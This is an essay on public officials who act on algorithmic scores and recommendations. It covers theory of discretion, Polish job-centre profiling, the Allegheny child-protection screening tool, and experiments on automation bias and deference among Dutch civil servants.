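# Civil servants who act on algorithmic recommendations: human oversight and the ethics of deference in public administration

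## How officials came to decide at a screen

In public administration, human oversight of algorithms means that software scores a case, flags it or recommends what to do, and an official can correct or refuse the result. Agencies that pay benefits, protect children, police streets or place people in jobs now work this way. The usual justification is that the software makes decisions more accurate and consistent, while the official exercises judgement and answers for the decision.

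Suppose a caseworker in a county child welfare office is reviewing a neighbour's report that two young children are often alone in the evening. The file also contains an older report that came to nothing and a score of 17 out of 20, which a program computed from the county's records on the family. She must decide by the end of the day whether to send an investigator. Judging by the call alone, she would not. She does not know which records went into the score, how much each counted, or whether one belongs to another family with the same surname, and nobody in her office could tell her. May she act on the score when she cannot check it? Waiting would not spare her the decision, since leaving the file alone is also a decision about the children. Somebody could have checked whether the score was accurate, lawful and fair before it reached her screen, but it is not obvious whether that was her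 job or her agency's.

### Discretion as a danger and a need

Political scientists call the caseworker a street-level bureaucrat, meaning a public employee who deals directly with individual citizens and has substantial discretion over their cases. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, proposed the concept for police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. They deal with citizens constantly and can affect their lives heavily, but they are short of time and information, so they take shortcuts. A police officer breaking up a bar fight arrests both men because he cannot stop to find out who started it. Judges in city courts that process tens of thousands of cases a year set bail without knowing the defendant's background. A risk score serves much the same purpose as these shortcuts, but the official did not devise it and cannot tell where it simplifies.

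Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful courses of action in a case. Evans, in *Social Services—Street Level Bureaucracies*, quotes a looser definition, under which an officer has discretion wherever the effective limits on his power leave him a choice. By that definition, an unsupervised clerk also has discretion to ignore the rules, and much of the old worry about street-level work was about this kind of discretion.

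*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), which popularised the term, gives an example from Boston. In December 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees got round the rule because they wanted to keep favouring their traditional clientele of elderly, poor white tenants. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, other people's files went missing, and project managers failed to report vacancies. Lipsky argued more broadly that such choices, added together, are the policy, whatever the legislature or head office has written down.

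Lipsky still saw reasons to leave officials some discretion. Some situations are too complicated for instructions (no police officer could carry a manual for every hostile encounter), and some tasks call for attention to the person, as when a teacher judges what a particular child could do. New York's drug laws of the period imposed life sentences on dealers, including methadone patients who had sold an occasional dose. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, charged such patients with lesser crimes whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done. As in the Boston case, a public employee was working round a rule written to bind him, though many people who deplore one case will approve of the other. Lipsky saw reformers respond to these competing concerns by alternately cutting discretion and restoring it. In 1980 he also thought that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people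 to "machines and programmed formats", but in parts of the Dutch administration that change was already well under way.

### From the grants officer to the grants program

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials came to decide at a screen in large Dutch agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under detailed law. It distinguishes three types of bureaucracy by what the computer does and who still makes decisions.

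| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports the official | Leads the process | Settles the outcome |
| What it does | Stores data | Assesses cases along a "virtual assembly line" | Runs and controls the process, and handles contact with citizens |
| Human part in a single case | Full | Partial | None |
| People the agency depends on | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
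| Room the law leaves the agency's staff | Ample | Little | None |

Their main example is the student grant. From the early twentieth century the Dutch state gave scholarships to gifted young people who were poor, and for a long time officials of the State Student Grants Department decided who was gifted enough, who was poor enough and how much each should get. The ministry saw a grant more as a favour than a right. Officials estimated the incomes of small shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and rang students to ask how they were getting on. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

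The department began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. At first the computers only stored information and printed the officer's decision. But automating one step requires standard input from the step before. A printed decision in a fixed layout requires fixed categories, which require a standard way of assessing applicants, and that standard determines in advance which facts are collected. Officers therefore lost discretion without anyone having to order them to stop using their judgment. By the early 1980s they still formally made the decision, but they could do little except accept or reject the award that the computer proposed.

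The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment in great detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers. The program calculated the award and printed the letter, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. After another reorganisation around 1996, the typists began to disappear too, because students increasingly entered their own data and the agency used records from the tax authorities and municipalities. The remaining staff built and maintained systems, managed the process, or handled questions and objections.

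A screen-level bureaucrat is an official who handles cases through a computer system that structures, scores or recommends the decision. The officer of 1982 fits this definition better than the typist of 1987, whom Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucrat, because the officer received a proposal and could refuse it. The caseworker with the score of 17 is in the same position as the officer. Whether she ends up merely pressing a button depends on her workload and on what happens to her when she refuses.

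The new system had obvious merits. Its decisions did not depend on whether an official had seen someone arrive by car, or on the official's opinions about girls and sewing. The losses are clearer in the case of traffic fines. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the later system a camera recorded the number plate, a central agency sent out a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

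Discretion in these agencies moved to the people who design the software. When they choose how to define a vague legal term or which databases to link, they decide thousands of cases at once. The designers of the student-grant system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses to turn them into code, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) identifies a moral drawback to this shift. Officials in an agency differ in temperament, some lenient and some strict, whereas software often treats every case as a single indifferent bureaucrat would.

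In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis report a study from 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson of the legal quality of decisions made with expert systems, programs that apply rules set down by specialists. Quality rose strongly where the system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it supported only part of the decision, because the civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis tentatively suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy, in which an official and a program share the work, may be the "third-best option" of the three, and so the worst. One early study of one kind of software gives only limited support to that conclusion, but it does count against the assumption that adding a person to a program combines the strengths of both.

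Bovens and Zouridis expected full automation where the law has an if/then form, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Much of child protection is closer to those fields than to student finance, because its law names interests for an official to weigh. There, officials now use software but have not been replaced by it. In *Data Discretion*, Gordon, Harlow and colleagues (2024) found something similar in local government during the COVID-19 pandemic. When much face-to-face work moved online, officials continued to exercise discretion, but much of it now lay in collecting and analysing data.

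### Relying on an output and deferring to it

An output is the score, flag, category, recommendation or draft that a system gives an official. In decision support, the official receives an output and then decides, while in full automation the output takes effect without her involvement. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, classes most present uses as decision support.

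The same agency can gain from software that supports officials' discretion and lose from software that replaces it. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst gets which case. When an algorithm replaced the managers, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. When the agency left people in charge and only suggested a completion date for each case, the share rose by about 4 points. These decisions concerned office workload, with no citizen's benefit or child at stake, so the figures do not apply to caseworkers.

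Reliance is any use of an output in reaching a decision. If the caseworker sees the score of 17, goes back to the old report, finds something she had skimmed and sends an investigator because of it, she has relied on the score. Deference is the narrower case of acting on an output because the system gave it, without making one's own assessment of the matter it settles. If she sends the investigator because the score is 17, without forming her own view of the danger to the children, she has deferred. An override is a decision that departs from the output, so she overrides the score if she closes the file.

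Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Snow pairs it with deference in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, an interview study of officials who use such tools. But only automation bias implies, by definition, that the official checked too little. An official who follows a well-tested system on a point she has no means of assessing has deferred, but she may have checked enough.

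How much an official can check depends on the software. A fixed-rule system, such as one that tests income against a limit, applies written conditions, so an official with the rule book and enough time could work out the answer by hand. A simple statistical score adds up points for characteristics that went with some outcome in past cases. An official who has the points can redo the sum, but it will not show whether a particular family resembles the families in the data. Anastasopoulos argues that tools built on statistical regularities mishandle atypical cases for this reason. A machine-learning program works out the relevant patterns from large sets of records, and there may be no calculation that an official could usefully follow. Santoro (2026) notes in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a system of this sort to screen reports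 about children.

Since about 2023, agencies have also begun to use language models to summarise files and draft decisions. A draft is harder to doubt than a number because it includes reasons. An official can discover that a summary has left out a letter only by reading the file, which the summary was meant to save her from doing. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a Nevada programme in which AI writes rulings on benefit appeals for a human referee to review. Critics there fear that a hurried referee will approve a mistaken ruling and that a court will be unable to correct it, because the court may not substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

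Some newer systems, which developers call agentic, carry out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for approval at each one. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe how such a system might sort applications, provisionally decide the routine ones and pass only the doubtful ones to an official. Santoro objects that review at the end of such a chain comes too late, because by then the designers have fixed the system's goals and trade-offs. His main illustration is an invented city, so he is arguing about how such systems could go wrong rather than documenting one that has.

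### Three questions about deference

Debates about officials and algorithms often run together whether officials defer, whether their review makes decisions better, and whether deferring is morally justified.

The evidence on whether officials defer in practice is mixed. The officials in Snow's interviews mostly combined the tool with their own judgement; some ignored it, and few deferred. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on American child protection, argues instead that officials short of time fall back on the recommendation. Its data show that after agencies adopted predictive screening, the number of investigations did not rise and the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. Neither method involves observing officials as they decide. The fall could have other causes, and interviews record what officials believe about themselves or are willing to admit.

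Review can make decisions worse even when nobody defers. Suppose a system recommends whether to investigate each of 100 files and gets 90 right. An independent-minded official overrides it in 20 files, correcting five of its ten mistakes but reversing 15 correct recommendations. The agency ends with 80 correct decisions. Even if she had corrected all ten mistakes, her other ten overrides would have introduced ten new ones, leaving the total at 90. The result depends on which files she overrides, so an agency that counts overrides as a sign of healthy oversight is measuring the wrong thing. The central complaint of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is that human review often fails.

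Neither kind of finding settles whether the caseworker may defer. People are often justified in acting on things they cannot verify. A doctor who treats a patient on the strength of a laboratory result has usually done nothing wrong, even if the laboratory made a mistake. A caseworker who follows a score that nobody has ever tested may have acted badly, even if the score happens to be right. If overrides like those in the 100 files are typical of her office, she has a reason to defer. The family may still have a claim that somebody consider their case and give them reasons, and a good average over 100 files does not obviously meet that claim.

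## Polish job centres and a Pennsylvania child-protection hotline

From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories. Since August 2016, screeners at the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score when they decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Both agencies left the final choice to the official. The Polish clerks nearly always kept the program's proposed category. The Allegheny screeners often went against the score, and a software fault later allowed researchers to see that the screeners did so more often when the score was wrong.

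### Three profiles for the unemployed

Polish job centres register unemployed people, pay benefits, and offer employment support such as training, internships and subsidised jobs. When the labour ministry began to plan profiling in 2012, more than two million people were on the register. In the previous year, fewer than 13 per cent of the unemployed had received employment support. The law gave priority to certain groups, but about 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to one of them, so clerks largely chose who got the scarce places. The ministry could not simply instruct the clerks, because the centres had belonged to local government since 2000, so it proposed legislation and supplied software.

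An amendment of March 2014 required every job centre to assign each newly registered person a "profile of assistance". Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling assistance for the unemployed person"), describes the three profiles and uses the centres' records to show what help people in each received.

| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
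| Intended for | Active people | People who need support | People far from the labour market |
| Help available | Job placement, and some other services if justified | Every form of help in the act | Advice, special programmes, supported employment |
| Longest action plan | 180 days | 540 days | 720 days |
| Job referrals, as a share of help given | 59.2% | 43.8% | 30.6%, all within special programmes or supported employment |
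| Internship referrals, as a share of help given | 2.1% | 9.9% | 0.8% |

Profile II gave the widest access, as far as funding allowed, but people in it could lose all their entitlements if they failed to cooperate. People in Profile III did not have to look for work, but they were excluded from the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed in practice. Single mothers, disabled people and people in the countryside were more likely to be placed in Profile III, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions.

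Accounts differ on the share of people in each profile. HIIG, a German research institute, gives 2 per cent for profile I, 65 per cent for profile II and 33 per cent for profile III. Flaszyńska puts the average for profile II at about 80 per cent. She also finds that profile III grew over the years and attributes this to the economic recovery, as the people left on the register were increasingly those who could not find work without intensive help.

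The program used a questionnaire with 24 questions. It filled in eight answers, such as age and education, from the register. The clerk asked the person the other 16 questions in an interview and picked each answer from a fixed list. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. The program then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. It added the points into two sums, one for the person's "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness" to enter it. It multiplied them by set coefficients and compared the result with fixed limits to propose a profile. The clerk could accept the proposed profile without giving reasons, or choose another and explain why.

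Anyone who knew the points and the limits could have redone this sum by hand, but the ministry kept them secret, arguing that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, obtained the questionnaire and the handbook for clerks after an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information. The ministry later gave researchers its internal reports, which showed that it had adjusted the formula until it put about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, so a person's profile could change even if their circumstances had not. The ministry estimated that the new target affected the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

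The ministry had tested the questionnaire in 24 centres on almost six thousand people, but it used the results to reach its target shares and did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concludes that the program failed basic methodological standards because the data about people were unreliable and the ministry had misapplied the psychometric model on which it based the scoring. The ministry's handbook for clerks also treated willingness to "undertake work without a contract" as a sign of the right attitude, although Polish labour law requires a written contract.

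### Why clerks seldom changed a profile

Clerks changed fewer than 4 per cent of the proposed profiles. Some accounts give a figure of about 0.6 per cent, but it is hard to trace to a stated period and number of cases, so the higher figure is safer to use.

Clerks left the profiles unchanged even though many job centres found profiling unhelpful. The ministry surveyed the centres in the spring of 2016 and received 327 replies. Flaszyńska reports that 44.6 per cent said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and another 21.4 per cent found it hard to say whether it was useful. About 80 per cent wanted the rules changed. The most common complaint, from 287 centres, was that the act attached the wrong forms of help to the profiles. Since the centres answered as institutions, the survey does not show what individual clerks thought. It is also better evidence about the consequences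 of a profile than about whether the program had put people in the right one.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the program still hesitated to correct it. They point to an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, the way managers passed the policy on, and working conditions. Clerks also differed in how far they took responsibility for the decision. Clerks can hesitate for any of these reasons without believing the program is right. A clerk who doubts a profile but keeps it to avoid explaining herself behaves differently from one who trusts software too much, but both leave the same entry in the records. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, criticizes earlier research for concentrating on officials' cognitive limits and neglecting such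 circumstances.

Some clerks got round the program without overriding it. They chose the answers from fixed lists, so they could enter one that produced the profile they wanted and then accept that profile. The records would show that the clerk and the program agreed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found these workarounds as well as a reluctance to correct profiles openly, so the figure of under 4 per cent leaves out some of the discretion clerks used.

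Unemployed people could also influence the result. The questionnaire eventually circulated on the internet, and Flaszyńska describes people who gave the answers that led to profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. Registration brought free public health insurance, which 41 per cent of those registering in the first half of 2019 named as their main reason. Job centres received bonuses for placing people in work, which encouraged staff to concentrate on those easiest to place. A clerk who moved a difficult client from profile III to profile II had to justify the change and help someone less likely to earn the office its bonus.

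### How the Polish scheme ended

In December 2016 Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, the national ombudsman, challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Commissioner objected that a person's profile could exclude them from help the job centre offered to others, without anyone having to give reasons that a court could review. The Commissioner also objected that the law let the minister decide by regulation which personal data the centres would collect, although the constitution reserves such rules for statute.

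The minister replied that accepting help was voluntary and that people could ask for a new profile at any time. The ministry said a profile came from matching a person's answers to a set pattern, so it was not the kind of "case" that belongs in a court. An appeal body would have had to assess an unrecorded interview and, in effect, repeat the profiling. The data-protection inspector pointed out that people were hardly free to refuse, since anyone who would not be profiled lost the status of unemployed person.

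This defence is hard to reconcile with the design of the scheme. Formally, the clerk made the decision and the program only advised, but the ministry described the outcome to the court as a matching of answers to a pattern. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that a human reviewer can lend legitimacy to a poor algorithm and let the agency shift responsibility for it onto frontline staff. In Poland it was hard to hold anyone responsible for a profile, because the clerk who accepted it did not have to give reasons and the ministry kept the formula it had written secret.

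In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the court unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister define profiling by regulation, with effect twelve months after publication. The ruling upheld the Commissioner's objection about where the rules on data had to be set out. But the court accepted the lack of a separate appeal against a profile, which the Commissioner had also challenged. It did not decide whether the program put people in the right profile.

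Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and the centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. Clerks may still use the questionnaire to help with interviews. The formula for the two scales stayed the same, but clerks no longer have to calculate a score. The most important change may be that they can offer anyone any form of help in the act, even when they still use the score.

### Scoring a call in Allegheny County

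A screener at the Allegheny hotline decides whether a report of neglect or abuse should lead to an investigation. She has the caller's account and can look up the family in county records on child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. These records contain hundreds of pieces of information, more than anyone could work through systematically on every call. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to reduce this information to a single number.

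De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain how the tool calculates its score. The county trained two statistical models on its referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other the probability that somebody will report the child again. The tool runs both models for every child on the call and converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by ranking it against past referrals divided into twenty equal groups. The screener sees only the highest score. If a call concerns two children with placement scores of 9 and 12 and re-referral scores of 14 and 17, she sees 17 and cannot tell which child it belongs to or which event it predicts. The tool does not display the inputs or explain the score.

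The two models predict placements and new reports, which are only indirect measures of maltreatment. The authorities decide on placements, and a new report depends on someone such as a neighbour or teacher calling. A closely watched family may therefore score higher than an equally dangerous family that nobody watches.

If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a screener can close the file with a supervisor's approval. She needs no approval to investigate a family with a low score. The caseworker with the score of 17 would have been free to decide either way.

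### What screeners did with wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, including facts about families' earlier contact with child welfare. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the proper inputs and compared the screeners' decisions with both sets of scores. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, covering about 19 months before the tool's introduction and 17 months after. They excluded calls on which the screener had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which left 11,802.

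| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct placement score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct placement score of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| All calls shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct score equal or lower | About 30% |

Screeners responded to the tool by shifting investigations towards families with high scores. The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it lacked the resources to investigate more. But screeners still closed about a third of the files that carried the mandatory label, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval, and they closed 43 per cent of the files that carried the label by mistake.

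Screeners were best at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share investigated hardly changed with the displayed score, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points. Scores that were too high had less effect on screeners' behaviour. Outside the top range, they treated families with inflated scores much like families whose scores were right. One likely reason is that a screener can act on a record of earlier neglect, but an unremarkable file gives her less reason to dismiss a high score. She also has most reason to fear closing a file on a child who later comes to harm.

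These results need caution because "wrong" here means different from the score the model would have given with proper inputs, and that score can itself be wrong about a family. The outcomes of investigations offer a partial check. Among investigated calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families who needed attention, but nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the families they left alone.

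A screener could correct for a faulty score without realising it was faulty. She could open the family's records, find the history that the tool had counted as zero, and decide on that basis. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the inputs, but they also think a neat list of inputs might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records. The screeners succeeded in correcting for individual families' scores, which is a different task from noticing that the whole system is returning zeros.

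After the tool was introduced, the share of Black children whose calls led to an investigation fell slightly, and the share of white children rose slightly. Among children with correct placement scores of 18 or more, investigations increased for both groups, by slightly more for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. Screeners' treatment of the high-scoring group did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

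In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the same hotline's decisions with those the score would have produced alone. They analysed four years of decisions and interviewed screeners. The score alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were sent to investigation. With the screeners deciding, the gap was 9 per cent. The screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for weaknesses they saw in the tool. The two studies are compatible because one compares the hotline with its own past and the other compares it with a hypothetical hotline that always follows the score. Allegheny never ran such a hotline, so the 20 per cent figure depends on how the researchers turned scores into decisions. The smaller gap also doesn't show which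 individual decisions were right.

Allegheny was still using a system of this kind in 2026, according to Santoro, but the evidence from the faulty scores ends in December 2017. Many screeners at that time had learned the job before the tool existed, and fewer of them will still be there. *Routinized Deference* found a fall in confirmed maltreatment at agencies with predictive screening, which is less encouraging than Allegheny's early results. In Allegheny's first 17 months with the tool, the share of investigations that led to a new offer of services rose from 18 to 21 per cent, and the share that ended without any service fell from 63 to 56 per cent. These findings concern different outcomes, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they make it risky to treat Allegheny's early results as typical.

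### Why the two agencies differed

No experiment has compared Polish job centres with the Allegheny hotline, and they differ in country, task and law as well as in software. Any explanation of why one group of officials overrode the software so much more often is therefore tentative, though some explanations fit the facts better than others.

A Polish clerk who accepted a profile wrote nothing, while one who changed it had to give reasons. This burden may help explain why clerks deferred, but Allegheny also made some overrides harder, and its screeners still closed a third of the files labelled mandatory. An extra step discourages officials most when they have little to put in the explanation. A screener who found that the last three reports about a family had come from the same hostile relative would have a specific fact to take to her supervisor. The Polish regulation required clerks to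 consider things like a person's "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but did not specify how much each factor counted. A clerk who disagreed with a profile could often offer only a different impression of the same person.

This suggests that information outside the score matters, and De-Arteaga and colleagues treat it as a key factor. Screeners could hear the allegation and open the records, and the fault affected neither. The Polish program used the register and an interview that the clerk had conducted herself. She might have noticed something in the interview that the fixed answers left out, but she had no separate file that could show her the program had the facts wrong. The national audit office found that people often misunderstood the questions and that the suggested answers could be read in different ways. If an answer was wrong for that reason, the clerk and the program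 would usually both be relying on the same mistake.

The effect of staff training is harder to assess. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the Allegheny screeners already knew how to read the records without a score, and doubt whether newcomers would do as well. The Polish clerks had also worked without an algorithm, choosing candidates for training and internships before 2014. Earlier experience may be necessary for good review, but the Polish evidence suggests it is not enough.

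Workload and time probably mattered as well. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska count working conditions among the causes of clerks' reluctance, and De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that screeners had time to inspect the original data. Neither study gives caseloads per official, so their workloads can't be compared directly. Overrides also had different effects. A screener's decision to send an investigator to a family with a low score resulted in a visit, whereas a clerk's decision to move someone into profile II only made that person eligible for programmes that had places for a small minority.

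### What an override rate can show

Agencies like to report how often their staff depart from a system, because the figure is easy to collect. It combines three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that officials change, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they change. The override rate *r* is then

*r* = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The ministry would have seen the same rate of changed profiles in very different situations. A rate of 4 per cent, close to the upper limit for Poland, could mean that the program was wrong in 4 per cent of cases and that clerks caught every error and changed nothing else. It could also mean that the program was wrong in 40 per cent of cases and clerks caught a tenth of the errors, or that it was wrong in 10 per cent of cases and clerks changed 4 per cent of profiles at random.

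A low rate of changes limits how many errors the officials can have openly corrected. If a fifth of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed fewer than 4 in 100 openly corrected less than a fifth of the errors, even if every change was an improvement. The true share of wrong profiles is unknown and hard to measure, because the act's standard is help "appropriate" to a person's needs. But the criticisms in *Are the algorithms misleading?* make it implausible that clerks changed so few profiles because few were wrong.

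High rates are just as ambiguous, as the example of the 100 files showed. In Allegheny, a screener who closes a file with a high score may not disagree with the score. The screener may accept that the family is at high long-term risk but see no point in a visit because a colleague investigated the same allegation last month. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly distinguish trust in a tool from adherence to it.

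Comparing *h* with *f* is more informative, because an official who can tell good outputs from bad ones will change the bad ones more often. For calls labelled mandatory in Allegheny, *h* was 43 per cent. The override rate for all these calls was 34 per cent, so *f* must have been below 34 per cent. The screeners could tell correct labels from mistaken ones to some extent, but they still investigated 57 per cent of the families labelled by mistake.

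An agency can calculate *h* and *f* only if it knows which outputs were wrong. The fault in Allegheny happened to reveal this, but De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that anyone could ethically obtain the same information by planting false scores in real reports about children. A safer way would be to have experienced staff decide a random sample of closed files again without seeing the output. These staff would also make mistakes, and they could not discover what had happened in the home if nobody had investigated. But they would have to read the file, which an official who accepts an output may never have done.

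## Experiments and field studies of officials who receive algorithmic advice

In experiments with invented cases, researchers can include a score that conflicts with the rest of the file and count how many people follow it. This would be hard to justify with real reports about children. Since 2020, researchers have run such experiments with Dutch civil servants and police officers, and with recruiters and bankers in Germany and Italy. Participants rarely followed the advice blindly, but it still influenced some decisions, and there are signs that people give more weight to advice that agrees with what they already think.

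### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a secondary school's board. The school had taken on three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. The two sources always disagreed about who was weakest. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed assessment, while a colleague with a 6 or an 8 had the bad one. The case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score although her record was good, inspired the scenario.

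The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The researchers included the consultants for comparison because people might follow a score out of respect for numbers or for experts, whoever had produced it. Earlier experiments on bail decisions had compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so they could not separate these motives from a special trust in machines.

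The first two experiments used members of the public, a reasonable choice because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. In February 2020, 605 people took part. Of those shown the algorithm's score, 11.5 per cent followed it and dismissed the teacher with the 4, compared with 11.9 per cent of those shown the consultants' score. In March, with 904 new participants, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. About four in five people in both experiments dismissed the teacher with the bad written assessment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the two samples and estimated that the odds of following the algorithm were between 0.77 and 1.48 times the odds of following the consultants, a range consistent with a modest effect in either direction but not with a large one.

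Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias. They tested whether participants preferred machines to human experts, so the test would not have detected someone who trusted scores from both too much. This limitation hardly matters in practice, because so few participants followed either kind of score.

It is less clear that the participants judged well. The teachers were invented, so nobody can say which of them deserved to go, and a participant who believed the 95 per cent figure had a strong reason to take the 4 seriously. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer human judgement despite evidence that an algorithm is more accurate. That cannot fully explain the participants' choices, because they were just as ready to ignore the consultants. They may have put more trust in a written account by someone who seemed to know the teacher.

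### A Moroccan surname

In the March experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow an output more readily when it fits one's own stereotypes or prior view. For about half the participants, the teacher with the score of 4 was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and for the others she had a typical Dutch surname. A surname is not evidence of how well someone teaches, so a low score should count equally against her under either name.

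Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent (about 47 people) dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan surname, and 8.6 per cent (about 35) when she had a Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). The one-sided test is defensible because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance. However, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they removed people who had misread the task.

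Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also expected more discrimination when the advice came from an algorithm, because its apparent objectivity might make people feel free to act on a prejudice. Instead, the gap between the two teachers was smaller with the algorithm. When the score came from consultants, 12.9 per cent of participants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 6.2 per cent the one with the Dutch surname. When it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance, and the researchers infer that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. Their experiment gives some evidence that people use advice selectively, but a one-point gap is very little evidence that they do so when the advice comes from an algorithm.

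The American research on bail that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review is more direct. In laboratory experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Stevenson found in Kentucky's court records that judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

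### Dutch civil servants after a scandal

In February 2021 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the task with 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. A few weeks earlier the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud.

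| | Public, February 2020 | Public, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Dismissed the low-scoring teacher, Dutch surname* | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Dismissed the low-scoring teacher, Moroccan surname* | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

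*Participants of Dutch descent only: 792 in March 2020 and 1,203 in February 2021.

The civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm than the consultants, and less willing to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname. Both differences were statistically significant.

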